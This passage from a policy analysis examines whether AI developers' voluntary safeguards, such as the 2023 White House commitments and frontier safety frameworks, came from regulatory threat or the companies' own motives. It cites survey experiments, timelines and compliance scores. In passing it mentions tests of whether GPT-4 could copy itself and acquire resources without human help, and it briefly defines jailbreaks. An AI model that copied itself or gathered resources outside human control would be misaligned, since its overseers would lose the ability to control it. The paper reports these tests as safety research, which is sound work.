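| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Cars | At least 60 miles per gallon for new cars by 2020 | At least 40 | At least 50 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonic insecticides | Ban | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales for crops that attract bees |
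| Plastic packaging | Ban on containers for prepared food and drink | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds might be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer |

Relatively modest steps made all three groups less inclined to seek the stricter law. The effect was strongest when the whole industry took part.

The modest steps varied in size. Malhotra and colleagues explain that neonics already had to carry labels on how to avoid harming bees, so training farmers went only slightly further. The modest tuna measure would have closed 20% of the tuna's waters at a time when 2–3% of the world's oceans were protected from tuna fishing. Respondents who changed their minds about tuna may have reasoned sensibly that a ban would now achieve less, so a company can forestall a law without misleading anyone.

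The effect was strongest when a whole industry acted, so a safety framework from one AI developer will probably do little to reduce demand for a law if its rivals publish nothing. The White House commitments of July 2023 came closer to industry-wide action because they covered most of the leading American developers. The wish to forestall regulation therefore better explains joint promises than a policy that one company writes alone, unless that company expects its rivals to copy it.

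Malhotra thinks companies use this tactic. He wrote for Stanford GSB in 2019 that firms may exceed what regulation requires in order to reduce support for stricter rules among citizens, activists and politicians. He describes this as an understudied reason for self-regulation, and mentions evidence that consumers care about price but not much about corporate responsibility. That evidence counts somewhat against the company reading, which often relies on customers. But many of AI developers' customers are businesses, which may worry more about an unsafe product than shoppers do about corporate responsibility.

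### When company action increases demand for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that voluntary action can increase support for legislation rather than weaken it. Their two studies examined how support for a law changed after companies announced that they were adopting a politically contested practice, such as using cage-free eggs. The effect depended on people's political orientation. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements in their own campaigns to inform the public.

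The two papers may be compatible because they cover different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary step, such as a ban on insecticides after companies had offered training. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had just adopted. A voluntary measure might convince people that the practice is feasible, making them more willing to require it of everyone, but also convince them that nothing stricter is necessary.

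If that is right, safety frameworks would increase support for a law like California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish them, and reduce support for compulsory licensing. A company that fears licensing would then have good reason to publish a framework, even if it expected the law to require one later. It might even welcome that requirement. Dana and Nadler cite earlier work on firms that adopt costly measures to trigger tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs.

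*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) used a Swiss national referendum to study how voluntary measures affect support for regulating what companies do in other countries. As its title indicates, its finding agrees with that of Malhotra and colleagues. People about to vote on a law have probably heard both sides argue about it, so this result is less open to the objection that respondents were considering the subject for the first time.

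### Household action and carbon taxes

Related experiments concern people's own actions. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, argues that private action can reduce support for government action by making people think there has been enough progress. According to Stanford University (2017), he surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan during an energy-saving initiative and asked them all about a tax increase on carbon emissions. Half received a checklist for marking the energy-saving steps they had taken. On average, people who received it were about 13% less likely to support the tax, whatever their political ideology. They also tended to think individual actions mattered more than the government's for achieving energy sustainability.

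The checklist changed people's answers just by reminding them of what they had already done to save energy. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who first read about the importance of individual action were less supportive of climate policy for agriculture. The effect on support for biodiversity policy was weaker, which suggests that people weren't simply tired of government.

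In the experiments in *Moderating spillover*, thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could even increase it. One condition for any reduction was that the policy appeared to impose its costs on individuals and not on industry. This qualifies Werfel's result and is not a failed replication, but it makes the result a poor guide to AI. A law on safety testing would impose its direct costs on developers, and voters who have never tested a model can't feel that they have already done their share of the testing.

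Surveys show that offering a green nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forcing or taxing them, can reduce support for a carbon tax. According to TABLE, a forum for debates about food and the environment, 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when a nudge was also available, although they could have chosen both. The difference was smaller in a replication, with 72% supporting the tax without the nudge and 63% with it. In a version that described the tax as painful, support was 46% without the nudge and 38% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The nudge was another government policy, so these surveys don't show whether a company's promise would reduce support in the same way.

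### Experiments on AI

To test whether AI companies' voluntary safeguards weaken demand for regulation, researchers would need to tell only some participants about the safeguards and then ask all of them about regulation. A search of recent preprints found no such experiment, but three studies come fairly close.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between paired proposals for regulating AI, whose features varied at random. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology companies, but only about a quarter as strongly. American, British, German and Chinese respondents favoured government, Brazilians slightly favoured the companies,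 and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

People seem to care much more about whether rules aim at safety than about who makes them, so a company might forestall regulation by convincingly offering safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg presented self-regulation as one possible design for the future, and did not tell participants that companies had already adopted safeguards. They also found no significant link between trusting technology companies and opposing AI regulation. If companies could reduce demand for law merely by seeming trustworthy, we would expect people who trust them to want less regulation.

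*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that 38% of people who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who had not read about them. A further study also found that this information increased support for a halt. These results support one half of the common-cause explanation, because news of harm increased demand for regulation without any action by a legislator. They also suggest that a new scandal could immediately undo any public reassurance that a company's safeguards had provided.

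The third study did vary safeguards, though it asked about support for a project instead of a law. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), respondents imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Among AI researchers, 54% supported the project when they heard nothing about safeguards, but only 22% did when the scenario said there were none. Those who heard nothing may have assumed that the company would have some. If the public assumes the same about today's developers, an announcement of safeguards may have little effect on opinion, but many people may change their minds if they learn that a developer has none.

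### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test would show each person one description of the AI industry, chosen at random. Giving each person a single version avoids a weakness of asking about the same law several times, which is that respondents may guess that they are supposed to change their answer. The descriptions could be:

- no mention of safeguards
- a statement that developers have adopted none
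- a promise by all leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities and publish safety frameworks
- the same promise by half of them
- the promise by all of them, with confirmation from outside auditors that they have kept it
- the promise by all of them, with the information that they made it after legislators proposed a law

The last version would test whether people's demand for law depends on whom they credit for the safeguards. People who think the threat of a law produced them may want to keep up the pressure, while those who credit the companies may feel they can ease it.

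The main outcome would be support for a law. Half the respondents would consider a law making the promised practices compulsory, and the other half a stricter one requiring a licence before release. This would test whether the difference between those laws explains why Malhotra and colleagues reached the opposite result from Dana and Nadler. Respondents could also send a message to their representative, which takes more effort than ticking a box.

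With six descriptions and two laws, there would be twelve groups. For the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the levels of support in the two groups being compared. A change as large as the one in the election study, from 29% to 38%, would need about 430 people per group, or 5,200 in all. A fall from 60% to 55% would need about 1,530 per group, or more than 18,000.

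Legislative staff would need a simpler design, because there are far fewer of them and they are busy. A survey of 200 staff from Congress and state legislatures, in which half read about the promise by all developers and half read nothing about safeguards, could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. It should measure how high a priority staff would advise their member to give the bill, since a bill can fail for lack of attention even if everyone in the office supports it. Staff who work on AI will already know about the real commitments, so the survey would have to describe a new safeguard or an imaginary one.

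### From opinion to credit

These experiments all measure opinions, and opinion is only one influence on whether a law passes. A 10-point fall in public support might kill a bill that was a few votes short, or make no difference to one that was never going to reach a vote. The experiments also leave out much of ordinary politics. Malhotra and colleagues asked people to suppose that companies had taken the voluntary steps. When AI companies make promises, critics can reply that nobody enforces them, and voters may hear that criticism as often as they hear the promises.

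These experiments also cannot show why any company acted, because safeguards may reduce demand for a law whatever the motive behind them. The results make it plausible that companies acted to forestall a law, which removes one objection to the threat reading, but they are equally consistent with the company reading. Even an experiment that found no effect on opinion would not rule out this motive, because executives could wrongly believe that their promises would reduce demand for a law.

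## The order of events from 2019 to 2024

The dates of AI companies' safeguards are more direct evidence of the companies' motives than experiments on opinion are, but the dates can be misleading. Companies can anticipate a law, and they often decide on a policy months before publishing it.

### Before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. OpenAI said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

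Members of Congress were then writing bills about deepfakes and automated decisions, not about how a laboratory should release a language model. OpenAI had also predicted in its April 2018 charter, before it had anything to withhold, that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. The order of events rarely gives stronger evidence for crediting the companies.

OpenAI lost little by holding back GPT-2, however, since it had no products to sell, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. From 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model, so withholding models, which began as a safeguard, had also become a way to make money. Other companies did not have to withhold theirs, and some chose not to. In September 2019, for example, Salesforce released the full version of CTRL, a language model slightly larger than GPT-2.

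Companies also began documenting their models early. In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented "model cards", short documents that explain what a model is for, how well it works for different groups of people and where it fails. OpenAI wrote cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in 2022 it published a longer "system card" on the risks of its image generator DALL-E 2. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that such reports were a big idea from civil society, but most of the inventors were company employees. Mitchell and her co-author Timnit Gebru had both left Google by early 2021 after disputes with management, and credit for the idea may belong to the researchers more than to Google.

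OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022, and more than 50 took part before the model's release in March 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The recruiting began before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and therefore before the public alarm that ChatGPT caused.

It also started before any serious American threat. In July 2023, in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) listed his administration's actions on AI. The first two were an AI Bill of Rights from October 2022, which had no legal force, and a February 2023 order telling federal agencies to protect people from discriminatory algorithms. Neither imposed duties on developers. But by August 2022 the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act was 16 months old, and European governments were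 discussing whether to extend it to general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's.

An early safeguard is stronger evidence that a company had its own reasons to act if the company was unlikely to have foreseen a law. Let f be the chance that it foresaw one. Suppose that a company with its own reasons and a company that foresees a law are equally likely to act early, and that a company with neither does nothing. An early safeguard then multiplies the odds that the company had its own reasons by 1/f. The odds rise tenfold if f is 0.1, but only by a quarter if f is 0.8. For GPT-2, f was probably very low. It was a good deal higher for the red-teaming of GPT-4, at least if OpenAI already expected to sell the model in Europe, so the red-teaming is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 safeguard even though both came before any American bill on the subject.

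### What officials asked for in 2023

On 4 May 2023 the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met Vice President Harris and other officials. According to the White House (2023) readout, officials called on them to "model responsible behavior" and to follow the AI Bill of Rights and a federal guide to managing AI risk, both voluntary. Biden dropped by and told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger" (Fortune, 2023). Harris came closest to a threat when she spoke of potential new regulations and support for new legislation in a statement after the meeting, quoted by CFO Dive.

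Akin's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* lists seven companies, including all four at the meeting, that had agreed beforehand to let the public test their systems. The test took place at a hackers' convention that August.

At the Senate hearing on 16 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for regulation and proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. Keegan (2023), in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*, writes that some executives "practically begged" for rules. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) reports that some experts and smaller competitors feared regulation would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because newcomers could not afford to comply. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, the law would then cost OpenAI little, or even benefit it if its rivals' troubles count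 as a gain, and OpenAI would do little to avoid it. The prospect of a law could still have influenced its safeguards, because a company that already tests its models is well placed to advise legislators on which tests to require.

In the clearest first-hand account of what happened next, Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that Biden and Harris had brought the executives in "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments". Officials then worked on the text with the companies, which "came back in July" with their promises. On 9 June Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, was already describing the commitments as something "we're working on right now". Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023), which quotes him, adds that officials chose the voluntary route partly because they worried that regulation would be too slow. The companies also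 took some initiative after the May meeting by asking for another, on cybersecurity, which the White House held.

The joint promise was therefore the government's idea, but an invitation is not a regulatory threat. If a company would have accepted the same invitation from a government that could not legislate, the company reading is correct by definition, even if the company would have promised nothing without being asked. Neither reading accounts well for a government that helps simply by bringing competitors together.

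Officials talked about legislation when they announced the commitments on 21 July. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Zients said that the government needed legislation to hold companies accountable and "to hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". His deputy, Bruce Reed, said that government would have to do much more and that he thought the companies recognised this. Both men presented legislation as a step that would follow the commitments, not one that companies could avert by signing. The White House text that the companies accepted describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime" and as only a first step towards binding obligations.

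So nobody explicitly offered the companies freedom from legislation in return for their promises, though they may have hoped for it. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) noted that the commitments fell well short of several bills then before Congress and could become a reason to delay them. Senator Blumenthal did not treat the commitments as a substitute for legislation. At his hearing four days later, he thanked the president but called them unspecific and unenforceable, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked for legislation at that hearing.

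Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *From Principles to Rules* that developers made their commitments after several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House, which suggests that the hearings helped to produce the commitments. Of the three hearings they cite, only the one in May came before the July signatures. Their statement is still true, because Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counts the July hearing as the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year.

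It is harder to say how frightening these events were. Zients told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), that the government would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but NPR found no exact plan for doing so. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), a December interview, Buchanan said that the government had "very little control over what companies put out" and had tried to take a light touch. But he had 42 days left in office and needed to defend his record against the charge of overregulation, so he had some reason to make the policy sound gentle.

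### The executive order

Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. They had more reason than the first seven to expect a binding rule soon, because the White House now said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action". Biden signed the executive order on 30 October.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the order compelled developers to give the government much more detailed information about their safety tests than they had promised to publish. It did not limit what they could develop. Schuett and colleagues note that its reporting duties covered only systems more advanced than any that existed at the time.

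The July commitments had almost the same limit. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and any other model already released. One office was behind both the commitments and the order, so the similarity need not mean that the companies had anticipated the order or that the order had copied the companies. In June Fortune reported that Zients's staff were preparing federal action on AI, and that senior officials were meeting two or three times a week about it while the administration sought commitments from companies.

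The signatories also knew that an order was coming, although the White House declined to give a date. The order is therefore more likely than any bill to have been the threat behind the July promises. It needed no votes in Congress and arrived about three months later. But an order that mostly requires information is not much of a burden on a company that already runs the tests.

### The eight commitments, one by one

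The commitments are very different promises, so whether the government produced them is a separate question for each one. The table compares each commitment with what signatories had done before July 2023. Model weights, in the third row, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has copied the model.

| Promise | Practice before July 2023 | What the promise added | Reading it supports |
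|---|---|---|---|
| Internal and external red-teaming | OpenAI had used outside experts on GPT-4, and Anthropic had studied biological misuse | Extended it to all seven companies and all major releases in scope | Company reading for OpenAI and Anthropic, unclear for the rest |
| Sharing information about risks | Companies published research and belonged to general AI bodies | New: a forum for frontier safety standards, and a promise to share with governments | Threat reading, or government as convener |
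| Protecting unreleased model weights | Companies guarded weights as trade secrets, with uneven success | Extended it to formal programmes against insider threats | Company reading |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI paid for reports of software bugs | Extended rewards to unsafe behaviour by AI systems | Mixed |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Microsoft had helped found a labelling standard in 2021, and Google had announced plans in May 2023 | Mostly new: robust marks from every signatory, and tools to detect them | Threat reading |
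| Public reports on capabilities and limits | Google, Meta and OpenAI had documented some models | Extended it to all significant releases in scope | Company reading for the idea, unclear for its spread |
| Research on bias, privacy and other social risks | Large signatories already employed researchers on these subjects | Very little, since the text sets no amount or deadline | Neither |
| Using AI against problems such as cancer and climate change | Google DeepMind had published predictions of protein structures | Almost nothing | Neither |

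The last two rows don't help show whether the threat of regulation mattered, because no legislator was threatening to punish companies for doing too little cancer research. The security commitment helps only slightly more, because companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", which a business would protect without being threatened.

Marking AI-generated content is the safeguard that best supports the view that the threat of regulation deserves the credit. Few users were asking for labels on their own pictures, but officials clearly wanted them. In his interview with Axios, Zients singled out watermarking and asked, "How fast does that happen?" In June the European Parliament had also voted to make companies disclose AI-generated content. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, expected Europe to pass its law soon,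 with effects around the world, so a company may have agreed to watermarking at the White House with the European law in mind.

If the threat of regulation produced the watermark promise, it produced one that is weaker than it first appears. The promise covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed a watermark, and it sets no date for developing one. It also leaves out text, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out at the time, though they did not know whether the reason was technical or political.

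The promise to share information led within days to a new industry body for safety research and standards, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched on 26 July. Five days is too short to design such a body, so the four companies must have been planning it while they were still negotiating with the White House. They are also the four whose chief executives attended the May meeting. Perhaps officials pressed those four hardest, or perhaps they invited the four that were already the most willing. Ee and O'Brien suggest that the White House's endorsement may also have helped by easing the companies' worry that cooperating on safety could break antitrust law. If so, the government deserves some credit for the forum because it made cooperation legally safer, without threatening anyone.

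Meta signed the commitments three days after releasing the weights of its language model Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. The commitments protect only unreleased weights. According to the White House fact sheet, companies should release weights "only when intended", and Meta plainly intended to release Llama 2's. This is what Manzini's "toughest firm principle" would predict, under which the least willing signatory sets the terms for everyone. The commitments also set no rule for what happens when red-teaming goes badly, so a company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its word.

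### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic signed the White House commitments on 21 July 2023 and published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. Wildeford presents the policy as an example of the individual company policies from which joint promises such as these commitments grow, but it was published after them. His account may still describe how testing spread, because Anthropic was studying biological misuse well before July.

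Anthropic's policy also came soon after several threats of regulation. On 8 September Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for a law that would license developers of advanced AI. The executive order was on its way, and Britain had been preparing since June for an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Such events came in almost every month of that summer, so any safeguard would have followed one closely, whatever caused it. Timing is therefore weak evidence that governments deserve the credit. The senators' outline cannot have prompted the policy, because eleven days is too little time to write one of that kind, though earlier warnings might have.

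OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, ten days after European negotiators agreed on the substance of the AI Act. But OpenAI had decided to write it at least six weeks before that agreement, since it announced on 26 October that it was forming a preparedness team and writing a policy for handling dangerous capabilities. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within five days. The framework let the board overrule the company's leadership on whether to release a model, and after the dismissal OpenAI had its own reasons to clarify who was in charge.

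The October announcement fits better with the Bletchley summit, which opened on 1 November. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, and six did so in the last week of October. Quartz reports that Britain had no plans for a specific law on AI. It still obtained those policies and an agreement on vetting models before release, which is hard to explain by the threat of regulation. The companies may have wanted to please a government that asked politely. They may also have been thinking of other governments at the summit, since the European Union was writing a law and Harris attended to promote Biden's days-old order.

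Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Two days earlier, US Senate leaders had issued a plan for AI policy that emphasised spending and left most rules to committees, which made a strict federal law look less likely, though California was considering a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety protocols. In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act was all but certain to become law, and governments gave it final approval on 21 May. According to Schuett and colleagues, the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Much of that overlaps with a safety framework. If regulation influenced DeepMind, European law is the more likely source.

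The Seoul summit, where DeepMind's parent company joined a pledge to publish such frameworks, also opened on 21 May. A summit gives a company a deadline and an audience, so it explains why a policy appears in a particular week much better than it explains why the company wrote the policy or what the policy contains. DeepMind planned to have its framework fully working by early 2025, and we can infer little from the publication date about whether it would have made the same plan without a summit.

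### ChatGPT as a common cause

It is hard to tell whether threats of regulation led to the safeguards adopted after November 2022, because ChatGPT may have caused both. Its effect on government is well documented. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, describes how Biden's science adviser took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show the president what AI could do. Levy attributes the executive order that followed to ChatGPT, which had "stunned the world". Reed told the Associated Press, in a story published by Fortune (2023), that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

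There is some evidence, though less, that the same alarm led companies to adopt safeguards without any help from government. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot produced disturbing replies in long conversations, including a declaration of love to a newspaper columnist. Within days, embarrassment led Microsoft to limit users to five questions per conversation. No law required this, and no legislator had had time to propose one.

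Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March under existing privacy law. Bathgate, in *White House targets close relationship with AI CEOs on safety*, reports that OpenAI would have to give people control over their data before ChatGPT could return. It returned about four weeks later with new privacy controls. The pressure came from a regulator that had already acted, which strongly suggests that the threat of regulation deserves the credit here. The two episodes show that bad publicity and government orders can each, on their own, lead to quick, narrow repairs to one product, but a promise to test all future models for biological risks is a different sort of measure.

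ChatGPT also started a commercial race, which should have weakened safeguards. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023 after years of keeping similar systems mostly in-house. The pressure to move quickly worked against the public alarm that was pushing companies towards caution, and nobody can say from first principles which was stronger.

The months between ChatGPT's release and the White House meeting in May offer a rough test of whether alarm alone was enough to make companies begin extending their safeguards across the industry. The most substantial safeguard to appear in that time was the red-teaming of GPT-4, which OpenAI had begun before ChatGPT existed. The industry-wide promises came after the White House asked for them. The government therefore has a fairly good claim to some of the credit for getting seven competitors to promise the same things, though perhaps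 more as a convener than as a threat.

However, five months is a short time, and large companies may just have been slow. The launch of the Frontier Model Forum shows that some of their plans were well advanced before the public heard of them.

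## Differences between AI companies facing the same threat

The companies that signed the White House commitments faced the same Congress and the same executive order, yet some did much more than others to keep their promises. A threat that was the same for all of them can't by itself explain these differences.

This helps the company reading less than it might seem to. Write b for a company's baseline, T for the size of the threat and e for how strongly the company responds to it, so that its safeguards s equal b + eT. Two companies then differ by

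s₁ − s₂ = (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂) × T

If both companies respond equally strongly to the threat, the last term is zero, and we can't learn anything about the threat's effect by comparing them. Suppose two companies' safeguards score 80 and 40, and would have scored 50 and 10 without the threat. The 40-point gap comes entirely from their baselines, but the threat still added 30 points to each score, which is three-quarters of the weaker company's total.

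Companies may also respond differently because the same bill would affect them differently. A law may apply only to developers above a certain size. European rules matter little to a company that sells nothing in Europe, and a duty to label AI-generated images doesn't affect a company whose models only write text. In such cases the threat could cause part of the difference in how companies respond, so we need to know which companies had the most to fear from it.

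### Sixteen signatories and thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues scored each signatory yes or no on 30 indicators, using public evidence up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 cases and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, with a yes on 25 of the 30.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
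| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

The overall average score was just over 50%. Versions of the paper give slightly different averages, and Adobe's score may be one cause. The text lists it as 36.7%, which would make the overall average 52.5%, but the reported averages of 53.3% for all companies and 44.6% for the September group are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.

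Companies scored lowest on average for protecting model weights, at 17% according to the abstract and 22.9% according to the results section. Only the 17% figure can be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 20.8%.

Low security scores do not necessarily mean poor security. Companies had promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how they did it, and undisclosed protections scored zero, the same as having none. Some signatories also had little to protect, because they mostly do not develop models.

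The July signatories scored 24 points higher than the September signatories. Wang and colleagues doubt that the July group's extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The September group kept its promises no better than the earlier signers, although an executive order was closer when it signed. This would be evidence that the threat at the time of signing didn't determine how well companies kept their promises, except that few of the September companies were likely to build models advanced enough to fall under the order's reporting duties. The White House even changed the scope of the commitments for them, from models more powerful than the industry's best to models more powerful than the company's own best.

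Inflection signed in July, but its score was similar to those of the companies that signed in September. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. The other six July signatories were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024, and they averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the ten non-members. The Forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, so membership may have raised the scores. The Forum may also have attracted companies with more safety work to report.

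### One company, two kinds of promise

Comparing promises within one company avoids some of these problems, because the threat and the company are the same. All 16 signatories reported what their models could do, a result that Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. OpenAI received credit for reporting its model's capabilities but not its limitations. Secrecy can't explain that difference, because the commitment was to publish both. The difference fits commercial benefit better, although OpenAI also received credit for publishing safety evaluations, which are harder to explain as advertising.

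Loosely worded commitments leave more room for such choices. A year after the July announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's rewards for finding flaws excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that such programmes arguably still met the commitment because it was so vague.

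Companies behaved more alike in marking AI-generated images and audio. The eight signatories whose models produce them averaged 84%, more than the average for any other commitment. The average for all 16 signatories was 92%, because companies without such models met the indicators automatically. Officials had pressed hard for these marks, so if the threat of regulation drove companies' behaviour, we would expect them to act alike. But six of the eight also sit on the steering committee of the body that writes the main labelling standard, and companies that share a standard will behave alike whatever their reason for adopting it.

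### Who kept the Seoul promise

The promise that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit is easier to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a risk reached one. In the extreme, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

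Four more companies joined later: Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which of the 20 have published a framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent information on some of them, up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Framework first published | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Mostly in operation by June 2026, according to the company |
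| OpenAI | December 2023 | Still putting it into practice in June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, four days before the pledge | Still putting it into practice in June 2026 |
| Magic, Naver | Summer 2024 | On METR's list in December 2025 |
| Meta | Early February 2025 | Fuller second version, mostly in operation by June 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft | Early February 2025 | On METR's list in December 2025 |
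| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version that August | Still putting it into practice in June 2026 |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | On METR's list in December 2025 |
| IBM | None for severe risks | Summary of its existing practices only |
| Samsung | None for frontier models | Framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None | Still none in June 2026 |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None | Still none in December 2025 |

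Of the original 16, ten had published something by the deadline, if we count xAI's draft. Three of those had acted before the pledge. Six others, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published within days of the Paris summit, so the deadline almost certainly determined their timing. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order about two weeks earlier, so the threat of US federal regulation is a poor explanation for those six. Europe's AI Act is a better candidate, because its duties for general-purpose models were due to begin in August.

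Some companies published a framework but did not keep the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept all of it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only nine of the twelve published frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and calculated that a company combining the best practices of its peers would reach 54%, three times the median score. Leading companies have since weakened some of their commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

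Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, shows how a company's beliefs can shape what it publishes. When Cohere signed the commitments at the Seoul summit, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, praised the industry for focusing on the concerns he called most pressing, including misinformation, data security and bias, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Cohere's framework, published nine months later, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting development or deployment. The summit may explain why Cohere wrote a framework, but the framework's contents fit the company's own priorities and customers.

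Two pairs of signatories share a home government, which removes at least one difference in their exposure to regulation. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in Abu Dhabi, but only G42 published a framework. The institute is a government research body, while G42 had just taken a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and needed American permission to buy advanced chips, so it had more reason to reassure foreigners. In South Korea, Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse, while Samsung's covers only AI on its devices. The country's parliament passed an AI law between the Seoul pledge and its deadline, so both companies knew that regulation was coming. Their products differed, however, and a model small enough to run on a phone poses fewer of the dangers that the pledge addressed.

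In these pairs, companies' markets and products seem to explain the differences better than their home governments do. The threat of regulation could still play a part, because a company that needs a foreign government's permission is exposed to that threat too.

### A voluntary code backed by a binding law

In July 2025 the EU offered AI companies a voluntary code of practice covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies could choose whether to sign, but they had to comply with the AI Act either way. The Commission promised signatories "streamlined compliance" and said it would list them publicly on 1 August, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, according to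 its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

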